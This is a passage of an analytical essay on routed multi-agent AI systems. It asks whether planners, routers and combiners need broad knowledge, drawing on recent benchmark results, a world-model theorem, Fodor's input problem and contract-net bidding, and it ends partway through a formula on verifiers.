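A controller may not need to store all the knowledge it uses. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write and run code on 729 tasks in three business systems: ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. In one experiment, they compared a single agent with two copies of the same model, one that planned and one that carried out the plan. Because the model was the same throughout, this tests whether a separate planning stage helps, but not whether a better planner would.

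Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.7% of the tasks alone and 74.8% as a pair, at 43% higher cost. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 78.7% alone and 78.8% as a pair. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so neither difference is convincing. The researchers suggest that the stronger model already plans well enough within a single run.

The pair's largest gain was 6.8 points, for Sonnet on ERPNext, which companies use for records such as orders and invoices. Of the 24 tasks on which the pair improved, 13 came from templates that the researchers had labelled hard because they chain several dependent steps. The planner spent much of its effort there inspecting the system before it wrote a plan, for example by checking how ERPNext defines a field. Inspection helps because field names can be misleading. Setting "so_required" to 1 allows invoices without sales orders, which is roughly the opposite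 of what the name suggests, and a planner could hardly guess that from general knowledge of business.

Bechard and colleagues also gave single agents the official documentation. With Sonnet, this raised success on ERPNext from 67.6% to 72.3% but lowered it on ServiceNow from 73.6% to 67.3%. Each page of ERPNext's documentation describes one kind of record and how to create it. Most of ServiceNow's pages are written for people using its web interface, while others list every available function without recommending any, and the agents used much of their step limit reading them.

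A controller that can search and read well could therefore direct work on subjects it knows little about. This weakens the argument from stored knowledge but doesn't defeat it. A controller will only check whether a contract sets a minimum purchase if it suspects the contract might, or if it knows enough to search for common reasons not to renew. Reading unfamiliar documents on any subject and picking out what matters is itself a broad ability, and Sonnet and Opus both have it.

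### Planning without knowing the workers

Many trained controllers learn to split requests and choose workers at the same time, which ties them to one pool of workers. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) introduces DeOrch, a four-step system that separates the two jobs.

1. The planner, a version of Qwen3-8B with further training, splits the request into subtasks and records which depend on which. It has no information about the workers.
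2. A separate component, the matcher, estimates how well the pool can handle each subtask. It uses a record of how each worker did on 55,676 test questions and gives most weight to the questions that resemble the subtask. It sends the planner six numbers that describe the pool without identifying any worker.
3. The planner decides how many workers each subtask needs and how they should cooperate. For instance, one worker can act alone, or several can debate.
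4. The matcher chooses the workers.

Training scored each decomposition separately from the cooperation plans that followed it. For each training request, the planner wrote eight decompositions, then eight cooperation plans for each decomposition, and the system ran all 64 versions. The reward for a decomposition was the average score of its eight runs minus the average over all 64, so the planner could learn which ways of splitting a request worked well across a range of later choices.

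Wu and Lu then tested the system on eight benchmarks that include mathematics, programming, travel planning and questions that need several facts. The workers were six general language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters each.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Strongest worker alone | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B as planner, without the extra training | 38.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B as planner, without the extra training | 36.6 |
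| Trained planner | 51.5 |
| Trained planner, one worker for each subtask | 50.4 |
| Trained planner, four workers it had never used | 50.2 |

General ability was clearly not enough to make a good planner. The 27-billion-parameter model planned no better than the 8-billion one, and with either as planner, the system did worse than its strongest worker alone. But the training that improved the planner used fewer than 4,000 requests, too few to teach a model many new subjects. The planner's knowledge of the world presumably came from Qwen3-8B's original training, and the further training taught it how to divide work.

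Part of that lesson may have been when not to divide a request. In the version with one worker per subtask, the system made only 1.68 worker calls per request, so the planner usually produced one or two subtasks. Choosing better workers probably explains little of the improvement, since the matcher beat the strongest single worker by less than 2 points when Wu and Lu tested it on its own.

DeOrch shows that one component doesn't have to do all three jobs. The matcher selects workers by comparing subtasks with past test questions, and doesn't have to write a plan. The workers do much of the integration by reviewing one another's answers or choosing among them. If any of the jobs requires a general model, a designer could use one for that job alone. Separating the jobs also made the planner easier to reuse. With the four new workers, the planner's score fell only slightly, whereas the score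 of Conductor, a trained controller that chooses its own workers, fell from 44.0 to 40.9.

A pool of narrow models would be a harder test. Every worker in these experiments was a general language model, so almost any subtask the planner wrote had a worker that could attempt it. For the shop owner's request, a planner that had no information about the pool might write "decide whether the penalty is worth paying", which none of the five narrow models can do. The planner would at least need a list of the kinds of work available, like the 24 task types in HuggingGPT's prompt, and would have to express every request in those terms. Finer subtasks take more planning, so narrower workers may need a planner with more knowledge.

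### A theorem about agents and world models

The experiments show that better planners help, but not that broad knowledge is necessary. A mathematical result in *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) seems to come closer to showing this. It proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. In the theorem, "world model" means transition probabilities, which give the chance that a certain action in a certain state will lead to each possible next state. Researchers also use the term for many other things, including video generators and simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

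The theorem makes several assumptions, which *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) restates:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action.
- The agent can see the current state in full.
- The environment is "communicating", meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
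- The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is deterministic and depends on the goal.

The agent must also be competent, meaning that its chance of success is close to the best possible for every goal in a large set. Under these conditions, someone can estimate the transition probabilities by giving the agent many goals and observing its choices. The bound on the error is of order 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals, a measure of how much planning they require. Making the goals four times as deep halves the bound.

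An agent's choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and an agent must choose between two goals for the next 100 pulls: that the door opens at most r times, or that it opens more than r times. A perfect agent picks the second goal when r is well below 70 and the first when r is well above it, so the value of r at which it switches reveals the probability. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when r is near 70, where the two goals are about equally likely. For n pulls, the width of this range grows as √n, so the error as a share of all pulls shrinks as 1/√n.

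The result does not extend to agents that pursue only one-step goals. An agent that can pull one of two levers once, to open a door, needs to know only which lever is more likely to work. It would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.6 and 0.1, so its choice reveals very little about the probabilities.

Whether the theorem supports premise 3, that at least one of the controller's jobs needs broad knowledge, depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the whole routed system, its environment is the outside world of suppliers, customers and bank accounts. A system that achieved a wide range of multi-step goals there would have to contain a model of that world. But the theorem applies to the system's behaviour as a whole, so it doesn't show which component holds the information. The clause finder might hold the information about contracts and the forecaster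 the information about sales, while the controller held very little.

Alternatively, the agent could be the controller alone. The pool of workers is then part of its environment, and its actions are calls to those workers. A controller that met the conditions would need a model of what happens when it calls each worker, such as how often the text reader fails on a blurred photograph. It would need to know about the outside world only as far as that world affects what the workers return.

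The theorem's conditions fit a controller badly. A controller rarely sees everything that affects the result, and some actions are irreversible, such as a shop signing a contract. The 2026 extension covers agents with a partial view and random elements, and it proves that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model of the environment. This makes the theorem more realistic but doesn't settle where in a routed system the model must be.

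The theorem's exemption for one-step goals may also cover DeOrch's planner, which writes its decomposition in one go, before any worker has acted. If the whole decomposition counts as a single action, the planner is a one-step agent and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem is more likely to apply to a planner like those in *PEAR*, which takes several steps because it looks at the results and plans again.

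In the theorem, "general" refers to a range of goals within one environment. A warehouse robot that could arrange its shelves in any way would be general in this sense and would contain a model of the warehouse, but not of contracts or medicine. The theorem would require a controller to have broad knowledge only if the environment covered many subjects and the controller, not its workers, had to predict what happens in it.

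## Choosing which model gets each subtask

Once a controller has split a request, it has to match each subtask to a model. Selection is a prediction problem, because the controller chooses before it has any model's answer. For each model m it estimates p(m, x), the chance that m will complete subtask x acceptably, and subtracts a weighted cost:

score(m, x) = p(m, x) − λ × c(m)

Here c(m) is the cost of calling the model, and the weight λ (lambda) sets how much chance of success the system's owner would give up to save one unit of cost. The controller picks the model with the highest score.

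Suppose one translator has a 0.80 chance of success and costs 10 units, while another has a 0.70 chance and costs 1. With a cost weight of 0.02, the stronger translator scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and the cheaper one scores 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68, so the cheaper one is chosen. The two tie at a weight of about 0.011, and below that the stronger translator is chosen.

The estimates can be rough as long as they rank the right model first. In this example, the controller could underrate the cheaper translator by 0.07 and still choose it. The controller also doesn't have to translate anything or explain its choice. Selection therefore seems easier than decomposition, but producing the estimates may still take broad knowledge.

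### Where the estimates come from

To build most learned routers, developers first run every model in the pool on the same questions and record which models answer correctly. An encoder model then turns each question into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that questions with similar meanings get similar vectors.

Developers can leave the encoder unchanged and train a small classifier to predict from a question's vector which models will succeed. Alternatively, they can look up the most similar past questions. If a model answered 16 of the 20 nearest ones correctly, its estimated chance of answering the new question correctly is 0.80. The matcher in DeOrch, the system that separates planning from selection, uses a similar lookup. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routers, including both of these methods, designs that rank models against each other, and designs that learn from feedback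 while in use.

Another method also gives each model a vector and compares it with the task's vector. If vectors had only two numbers, one for language and one for arithmetic, a translator might have (0.9, 0.1) and a sales forecaster (0.1, 0.9). A subtask purely about language would have (1, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.9 for the translator and 0.1 for the forecaster. Real vectors are much longer, and training sets their numbers without labelling them. *ICL-Router* (2025) combines vectors with a language model. An encoder turns the query into a vector, a small two-layer network converts it into a form the language model can use, and the language model picks one of eight open models.

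HuggingGPT's language model chose among experts by reading their descriptions. Test results may be a better guide. In *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) profiled each language model by its answers to 48 questions. To choose the questions, they gave 240 candidates to four models of increasring strength, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5. They discarded questions that all four models failed, and those that a weaker model answered correctly and a stronger one missed, then sorted the rest into four levels of difficulty by how many models succeeded. They took three questions from each level in each of four fields (programming, quantitative reasoning, basic maths and general knowledge). A profile is a grid with a row for each field and twelve columns running from easy to hard, with a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each mistake.

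The system compares the query's vector with a vector for each field and gives the fields weights that add up to 1. Suppose a query gets 0.7 for basic maths and 0.3 for general knowledge, and the model answered the ten easiest maths questions and the six easiest general ones. The weighted profile is then 1 in the first six columns, 0.7 in the next four and 0 in the last two. A small network combines this profile with the query's vector to predict how often the model will succeed. The network learned from 14 models' success rates over ten attempts at each training question.

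Wang and colleagues' system runs one model in several roles, so it doesn't use these predictions to choose among models. The network's representation of that model's competence helps decide which roles to activate and which of them should exchange messages. But their experiment compares ways of describing a model to a controller. They removed or replaced parts of the description and measured average accuracy on three tests, covering programming, maths and general knowledge.

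| Information supplied | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Query and test profile | 90.84 | 2,360 |
| Test profile only | 88.29 | 2,758 |
| Query only | 87.82 | 6,011 |
| Query and written description of the model | 87.74 | 4,737 |

The written descriptions, which summarised details such as the model's size, gave no better accuracy than having no information about the model. They reduced the number of tokens by about a fifth, while the test profile reduced it by three-fifths. These token savings are more convincing than the differences in accuracy, which are small. On the 153-question general knowledge test, the profile gave five more correct answers than the description.

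The predictions were moderately accurate. On 28 questions that the network had not trained on, predicted and actual success rates had a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. The average error was 0.23, nearly three times the 0.08 gap between the two translators' scores. Errors that affect both translators equally would cancel out, but predictions of this quality would still get many close choices wrong while getting the obvious ones right.

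A new model can be added without retraining by testing it on just the 48 questions, which uses about 40,000 tokens on average. But a speech model or a sales forecaster couldn't answer these questions, so a pool of narrow models would need different tests for each kind of work.

### Simple routers and language-model routers

A router can raise accuracy only if the models fail on different requests. Suppose a strong model answers 80% of requests correctly and a weaker one 70%, and their failures are independent. Both fail on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of requests, so a perfect router, which researchers call an oracle, would reach 94%. Only the weaker model succeeds on 14% of requests, and only the stronger one on 24%. With λ at zero, switching requests to the weaker model helps only if more of them come from the 14% than from the 24%. A router that switches at random does worse than always using the stronger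 model.

Real routers fall well short of the oracle. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models. Most methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. Their main weakness was failing to pick the model that could answer. Changing the encoder or adding many more models to the pool made little difference.

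*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) compared routers that used an ordinary text encoder with routers that used a language model's internal state, called its hidden states. The hidden states gave better results, though the researchers could only partly explain why. But on requests unlike the training data, with λ at zero, no router beat sending everything to the best single model.

That result concerns accuracy, so routers might still save money on unfamiliar requests. The experiment also tested only one encoder of each type. A language model can answer the same query differently on different attempts, so some of the cases where the best model failed and another succeeded may have been luck, which no router could predict.

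These studies provide little evidence that more sophisticated routers make much better choices. Consistent with this, the versions of Conductor with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters choose the same workers. The studies also show that learned routers of every sort do poorly on unfamiliar requests, which a general assistant would receive constantly.

Routing can help much more when each model in the pool is narrow. The studies routed queries among language models that can attempt almost any question, so the best single model was hard to beat. Suppose that five narrow models each succeed on 90% of requests of their own kind and on no others, and that the five kinds are equally common. Sending every request to one model would succeed 18% of the time. A router that recognises the kind of request 95% of the time, and sends it to the right model, would succeed 85.5% of the time. Telling a translation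 request from a forecasting request is much easier than predicting which of two chat models will fail on a particular algebra problem. If the pool contained forty translation models, choosing the best one would be hard again, but a wrong choice would lose only the difference in quality between two translation models.

A pool of specialist models makes selection more important but, for most requests, easier. Identifying the kind of request may still be hard, and arguably always requires something more general than the specialists.

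### Fodor's input problem

The argument comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the "input problem" in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He used it against massive modularity, the hypothesis that the human mind consists entirely of specialised mechanisms called modules. Applying the argument to routers is an analogy.

Clarke's *The Mind Almost Works That Way* describes Fodor's example of a mind with two modules, one for thinking about triangles and one for thinking about squares. Each module switches on when it receives a representation with the right label, so something must attach the labels first. The argument has six steps when applied to a routed system.

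1. Each specialist works only on inputs of its own kind.
2. Before a specialist starts, something must have labelled the input as being of that kind.
3. Either one mechanism labels all the inputs, or each kind of input has a labelling mechanism of its own.
4. A mechanism that labels all the inputs must take in everything that the specialists take in between them, so it is less specialised than any of them.
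5. If each kind has its own labelling mechanism, something must already have decided which inputs go to which mechanism, and step 3 applies again.
6. This cannot go on for ever.

Therefore some mechanism must be less specialised than the specialists.

If the argument is sound, it refutes massive modularity, which allows no exceptions. It is a much weaker objection to a routed system, because the builders can include a less specialised sorter. A sorter can be less specialised than the models it serves without being general. For example, a mechanism that separates triangles from squares handles both shapes, but nobody would call it general. An assistant meant for every kind of request would need a sorter that accepts them all, but that doesn't mean the sorter must know much about any of them.

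Fodor also argued that sorting can take thought. Some evolutionary psychologists believe people have a module for detecting cheats, which works only on social exchanges such as buying a used car. Before it can start, something has to recognise that a social exchange is going on. No sight or sound marks all such exchanges, and Fodor thought it very unlikely that a specialised mechanism could infer them reliably from subtle cues.

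This point applies to routers better than the six steps do. The shop owner's clause finder works on contracts, and a document headed "Supply Agreement" is easy to recognise. But suppose the supplier emails, "Same terms as last year?" and the owner replies, "Fine." That exchange may well be a contract. Routing it to the clause finder requires some knowledge of how people make agreements, and probably some knowledge of law.

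### Cues, enzymes and sentences

Fodor's critics have tried to show that modules can get the right inputs without a general sorter. Collins (2001), in *Fodor Encapsulated*, called the input problem "a splendid argument" but suggested that simple cues could trigger many modules by default. Seeing a face, for example, could trigger the module that attributes thoughts and feelings to others. This would explain why people think dogs devise elaborate schemes to get a second dinner. The cue is crude, but the module has enough built-in information to produce these attributions.

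Software has plenty of such cues. A rule can send every photograph to the text reader and every spreadsheet to the forecaster without understanding either. Collins conceded that cues would not work for a cheat detector, though he doubted that people have one. By 2005, in *On the input problem for massive modularity*, he held that massive modularity faces no problem in principle. He accepted that how minds sort their inputs is a real practical problem, but called it "a problem for everyone", including those who believe in a general reasoning mechanism. Routed systems face the same problem even with a general model in charge. Its generality doesn't explain how it recognises an informal contract, and it may fail to recognise one.

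Clark Barrett's *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* disputes the second step of the argument, that something must label an input before a specialist can respond to it. The paper compares modules to enzymes, the proteins that drive chemical reactions in cells. Many kinds of enzyme float in the same fluid, and nothing sorts the molecules for them. Each enzyme binds only to molecules that fit its binding site, changes them and releases the products, which other enzymes may then pick up. Modules could likewise draw on a common pool of information, with each responding only to what fits it.

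Barrett and Kurzban give a simpler example in *Modularity in Cognition*. Light and sound reach both the eyes and the ears, but eyes respond only to light and ears only to sound, so no device has to direct each to the right organ.

The early steps of the shop owner's plan could run without anything assigning turns. The text reader responds to the photograph by adding Portuguese text to the pool. The translator responds to the Portuguese by adding English text, and the clause finder responds to the English.

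This blocks the regress, but the specialists now have to do the sorting. Each needs a recogniser that checks every item in the pool and rejects what doesn't fit. A pool with 1,000 specialists and 50 items requires 50,000 checks, though most can take little compute. The clause finder's recogniser also has to handle the informal email. *Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes* (2014) argues that the model avoids the regress only with serious drawbacks.

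Barrett and Kurzban distinguish between access and processing. A mechanism can access a vast amount of information and still do only one thing with it. They borrow the example of an internet search engine, which covers the whole internet but is a specialised device. In their view, a module's domain consists of inputs with a certain form, and a mechanism doesn't have to understand what its inputs mean.

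Carruthers's *On Fodor's Problem* similarly distinguishes between restricting the inputs a system accepts and restricting the stored information it consults while processing them. Carruthers thinks the second restriction matters more, because a system that had to consult everything it knew would face an unmanageable number of combinations. A module could accept a thought on any subject and still consult very little information to process it.

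Carruthers also suggests how one specialist could serve all the others without understanding their subjects. The language faculty, itself a module, can combine the outputs of different modules into a single sentence. When someone says that sentence in inner speech, it becomes available to all the modules at once, so nothing has to divide it up by subject first. A routed system could similarly post every intermediate result in plain English, provided that all its models could read it. A sales forecaster that accepts only columns of numbers would need its own translator.

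### When the request is new

Huang (2014), in *The Nativist Input Problem*, agrees with these replies that Fodor's original argument fails, but raises a different difficulty for evolutionary psychologists, who hold that the mind's modules are innate. Modules that select their own inputs may select poorly in situations for which evolution did not prepare them.

The argument starts from the idea that modules use heuristics, rules of thumb that work well in some situations and badly in others. For example, a female guppy that copies other females' choice of mate usually does well enough in its natural environment, but copying would fail if those choices carried no useful information. To use heuristics reliably, a mind must work out which situation it is in so that the right heuristic operates. This requires uncertain inference, and if the mind contains only innate heuristics, a heuristic must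 do that too. Natural selection made those heuristics reliable in the situations our ancestors repeatedly faced. There is no reason to expect them to be reliable in very different ones, such as an expedition to Antarctica. Yet people manage Antarctic expeditions, so Huang concludes that the theory leaves something out.

The same objection applies to Barrett's enzymes. They find the right molecules inside a cell because evolution fitted them to that environment, but they don't do so reliably elsewhere.

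Huang argues that saying modules can learn doesn't help those who believe in innate modules, because the learning they describe has strong built-in limits. The limits that make it easy to learn what an ancestor needed would tend to prevent someone from learning what a very different situation requires.

This commitment doesn't apply to routers, because their developers can train them on anything and retrain them when new kinds of request appear. Huang's argument therefore doesn't show that a router must fail on unfamiliar requests. But training data limits a router much as evolutionary history limits a module, and the results in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* are what we would expect from this analogy. The routers learned which model to use for familiar requests, but did no better than the simplest policy on unfamiliar ones.

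More varied training data would help. An encoder trained on text about every subject might also help, because it can place an unfamiliar request near familiar ones. For example, the question of whether a lease on a fishing boat renews automatically is close to the shop owner's question, so such an encoder would probably give the two similar vectors.

### Letting the specialists bid

Barrett's modules have a counterpart in computer science that is 25 years older, the contract net protocol. Reid Smith published this procedure for sharing work among computers in 1980. A manager with a task broadcasts a brief description of it, the requirements for bidders, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Specialists that meet the requirements send bids. The manager compares the bids and awards the task to one bidder, which can then divide the work and announce the parts in the same way.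 Drexler's collection of AI services would likewise need some way to match tasks to services.

Under both schemes, each specialist assesses whether a task suits it, so no central component needs a full account of what every specialist can do. Only the contract net has a manager, which must describe the task and compare the bids. If every bid includes a chance of success and a price, the manager only has to score each bid with the selection formula and pick the highest.

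Sperber's *In Defense of Massive Modularity* describes how modules can compete for limited processing power without a manager. When several modules could respond to something, the one with the most salient input gets more of that power. For example, someone who sees a wet street in the morning will normally infer that it has rained. If they remember that it is the first of the month, when the council washes the street, that fact becomes salient and they don't draw that conclusion. On Sperber's account, no higher mechanism has to decide that the date is relevant.

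A language model can produce a bid in several ways. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) compares some of them. Developers can ask the model to evaluate its own answer, although the result depends on how they word the question. They can measure how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words, since an even spread suggests uncertainty. Or they can train a linear layer to predict success from the model's hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers in that study. None of these methods requires the bidder to have information about the other specialists.

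Suppose the shop owner sends a voice recording, which none of the five models accepts. In Barrett's scheme, the recording stays in the pool, and the owner never gets a reply unless a separate mechanism checks for unclaimed items. Under the contract net, the deadline passes without a bid. This is a clear signal that the pool of models lacks something, and simple code can tell the owner so. If another model could be useful with a modified task, the manager would have to rewrite the announcement, which is decomposition again. An ordinary classifier does worst because it always ranks some model first. It needs a minimum score below which it selects no model.

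Bidding helps less when a specialist wrongly recognises a request as one it can handle. If the owner sends a photograph of a cracked wall and asks whether the building is safe, the text reader may accept the request because its recogniser tests the form of the input, and photographs pass. Asking the text reader to estimate its chance of success might prevent the mistake, but only if it had learned to give low estimates for pictures without writing.

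Specialists that overrate themselves cause more trouble. Suppose translator A bids 0.95 when its true chance of success is 0.60, and translator B accurately bids 0.80. If they charge the same, A wins and the system's chance of success falls from 0.80 to 0.60. Even unbiased bidders can mislead the manager. Suppose ten translators each have a true chance of 0.70, and their bids have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the ten bids will average about 0.85, because the winner tends to be the one that overestimated most.

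A contract net can correct for this by keeping records. If A has bid 0.95 on a hundred jobs and succeeded on 60, the manager can treat its next bid of 0.95 as 0.60. This takes only counting and no knowledge of Portuguese. But a person or system must first judge whether each translation was good, and that may take a great deal of knowledge. The records also help little with a new kind of task, because A's past results are weak evidence of how it will do.

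Barrett's scheme has no step for comparing bids, so a specialist that responds too readily will take work that another would do better. In cells, natural selection has tuned the enzymes to limit such errors. Barrett also points out that enzymes can regulate other enzymes by attaching chemical tags, and a software system could have a component that similarly restrained specialists that respond too readily. Its designers would still need a rule for when to restrain them, and the obvious source is the kind of record that a contract net's manager would keep.

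### Accepting every request and understanding it

Fodor's six steps show at most that a routed system needs a component that accepts every kind of input, as a machine that sorts letters by postcode accepts mail on any subject without understanding it. To show that selection needs a general model, one would have to show that this component must also reason about what it receives, as a triage nurse reasons about what might be wrong with each patient.

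Whether the component that chooses models must itself be general depends largely on what the planner has already done. HuggingGPT's plans gave each subtask a type, so ordinary code could do the first round of selection. If a subtask is labeled "translate this text from Portuguese", code can find the translator in a lookup table, and if there are several candidates, it can rank them by their test results. A component that does this can be narrow by any of the usual measures, although the planner that wrote the label may not be.

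Without such labels, the router has to infer the type of task from the request itself. An encoder and a small classifier can often do this using the encoder's stored knowledge, even though the encoder can't perform a broad range of tasks on its own because it produces only vectors.

Some cases, like the informal email, still require reasoning about the content just to assign the right type. A system can handle some of these by trial, sending the email to the clause finder and checking whether the result is sensible. Checking the result avoids a hard prediction, and it is practical when calls take little compute and mistakes are easy to spot. But if the clause finder returns "same terms as last year" as a contract term, something has to recognise that the answer is correct and that the next step is to find last year's contract.

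## Checking and combining the results

Once the specialists finish, the controller has to combine their outputs into a reply. This integration involves three tasks that require very different amounts of knowledge: formatting the results so they are readable, judging which are right when they conflict or look doubtful, and noticing when one result changes what another implies.

Formatting the shop owner's reply would take only a template with blanks for the minimum purchase, the forecast and the penalty. Judging would be needed if one translator read the minimum as 1,200 and another read it as 12,000. Comparing the forecast with the minimum requires noticing that the forecast is monthly and the minimum is yearly.

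### A monthly figure read as a yearly one

Suppose the forecaster returns 75 without saying that it means units per month, and the combiner treats it as sales for the year. The combiner subtracts 75 from 1,200 and reports a shortfall of 1,125 units and a penalty of 4,500 euros, when the correct figures are 300 units and 1,200 euros. If the shop earns 10 euros on each unit, the mistake reverses the advice, because the owner would seem to be paying 4,500 euros to earn 750.

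A combiner could catch this by comparing the forecast with the past sales in the spreadsheet. If the shop sold about 900 units last year, a forecast of 75 would mean a drop of more than 90%. The combiner would have to make this comparison unprompted and have learned that shops rarely lose nearly all their sales without warning. It might also flag that a shop selling 75 units a year was offered a minimum of 1,200, though both checks take some understanding of business.

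Typed outputs can replace that understanding here. If every model must state a unit and a period with each number, the forecaster returns "75 units per month" and the clause finder "1,200 units per year". A few lines of code can then block the subtraction of one from the other, or convert the first to 900 units per year, without any information about shops or contracts.

But code can only compare the labels it receives. If the forecaster wrongly labels its figure as yearly, the code will still do the subtraction. The word "unit" may also mean different things in the two documents. If the contract counted cases of 12 bottles and the spreadsheet counted single bottles, 900 bottles would be 75 cases, and the penalty of 4,500 euros would be right after all. Something has to read the contract with the question in mind to find that out. Types also work best for quantities. A designer can require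 a unit for a sales forecast, but no such label would show whether a legal opinion is sound.

### Choosing an answer by counting votes

When several models answer the same question, a combiner can choose among the answers without understanding any of them. Zhang and Yao (2026), in *OrchSLM*, tested how well this works with seven open language models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, including one maths specialist. Each model answered every question 50 times without access to the others' answers. For each test, Zhang and Yao drew 20 of those answers per model and used a scoring rule to choose one, then repeated the draw ten times.

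The rule gives each candidate answer *a* the score

W(a) = α × Agg(Mᵢₐ × rᵢ × Pᵢₐ) + (1 − α) × Σ(rᵢ × Pᵢₐ)

Here Pᵢₐ is the share of model i's samples that gave answer a, rᵢ is the weight the rule gives to model i, and Mᵢₐ is 1 if a is the model's most frequent answer and 0 otherwise. The rule has three settings:

- κ (kappa) controls trust. Each model's weight is proportional to its known accuracy raised to the power κ. At zero, all models count equally, and at very high values only the most accurate one counts.
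- Agg controls how support adds up. "Sum" adds the support of every model that prefers an answer, while "max" keeps only the strongest supporter.
- α (alpha) controls which samples count. At 1, a model supports only its most frequent answer. At 0, all its samples count, and Agg has no effect.

Suppose three models calculate the shop's shortfall. Model X gives 300 in 90% of its samples and 1,125 in the rest. Models Y and Z each give 300 in 40% and 1,125 in 60%. X has a known accuracy of 0.8, and Y and Z each have a known accuracy of 0.6.

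| Settings | Score for 300 | Score for 1,125 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0, α = 0 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 300 |
| κ = 0, α = 1, sum | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1,125 |
| κ = 0, α = 1, max | 0.30 | 0.20 | 300 |
| κ = 2, α = 1, sum | 0.42 | 0.32 | 300 |

The same samples can therefore produce either answer. Majority voting and always using the best model are special cases of this rule.

Zhang and Yao tested the rule on competition maths (MATH-500), school arithmetic (GSM8K), difficult science questions (GPQA) and questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro). They compared the best settings with an upper bound, the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly. The table gives percentages.

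| Test | Best single model | Best settings of the rule | Some model right | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 85.4 | 6.0 |
| GSM8K | 90.9 | 91.7 | 97.6 | 5.9 |
| GPQA | 40.2 | 43.3 | 78.5 | 35.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.6 | 64.0 | 84.2 | 20.2 |

The trust given to each model mattered most. Weighting the models equally lowered the best GPQA score from 43.3% to 39.1%, while the choice between sum and max never changed a score by a full point. But these scores use the settings that turned out best in hindsight. When the researchers chose settings on some GPQA questions and tested them on others, the rule scored 41.2%, only half a point above the best single model.

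Adding models could even make the choice worse. In a smaller experiment on GPQA, three models combined by a fixed voting rule scored 43.9%, and at least one of them was right on 65.2% of questions. With three more models, at least one was right on 75.8% of questions, but the voting score fell to 35.9%. The added models gave some right answers and many confident wrong ones.

### How much of the gap is luck

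Zhang and Yao conclude that on the science tests a correct answer is often present but the rule can't reliably identify it. Because a model can be right by chance, the presence of a correct answer doesn't mean that the models had the knowledge and the combiner failed to use it.

GPQA questions have four options. The chance that seven independent random guessers include the right one is

1 − (3/4)⁷ ≈ 0.87

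So seven guessers with no knowledge of science would score 87% on the upper bound, compared with 78.5% for the seven real models. This assumes that the bound gives each model one chance per question. Zhang and Yao don't define the bound formally, but their results suggest that it counts only each model's most frequent answer. With six models on GPQA, the bound was 76.6% when each model answered once and 75.8% when each answered five times. If every answer counted, the bound should have risen with the extra answers.

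A model that knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest would score 40%, about the same as the best single model on GPQA. If seven such models knew the same fifth and guessed independently, at least one would be right on 89% of the questions. Yet no combiner working only from their answers could expect to score above 40%. The 49-point gap would come from lucky guesses, not from knowledge the combiner failed to use.

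Real models don't guess independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. Shared errors reduce the number of lucky hits, so the 87% is a reference point, not an estimate of luck's contribution. The luck explanation still fits the pattern across tests. The gaps are small on the two maths tests, where answers are hard to guess. The gap on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options, is between those and the gap on GPQA.

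In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models. The best model answered 90.5% correctly and a majority vote 84.3%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. From this they infer that the collective "knows" the answer. But if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would pick the right option 98.7% of the time. Chance doesn't fully explain the models' answers, though, since those that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. When 14 models share a mistake and the fifteenth is right, it may know the answer or may have picked it by chance. Asking the same questions without options would help distinguish the two.

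Tasks that nobody can complete by guessing give a cleaner measure. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3.5-9B attempted each of a set of command-line tasks 32 times, and a model then had to pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. Random picks succeeded 42.0% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B's own picks 54.2%, which closed 28% of the gap between random and perfect picking. On a harder set, its picks raised success from 21.6% to 35.8% and closed 41% of the gap. The rest of each gap comes from tasks where the small model produced a working solution but failed to recognise it.

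### When checking is easier than solving

A combiner needn't understand a result if a fixed procedure can test it, even if finding the result took great skill. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from the last by an accepted rule, whatever the theorem is about. A unit test runs a program on an input and compares the output with the expected one. A database lookup can confirm a company's registration number.

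How much a checker helps depends mainly on how often it accepts wrong answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a system that makes N attempts at a task and submits one at random from those the checker accepts:

P(success) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

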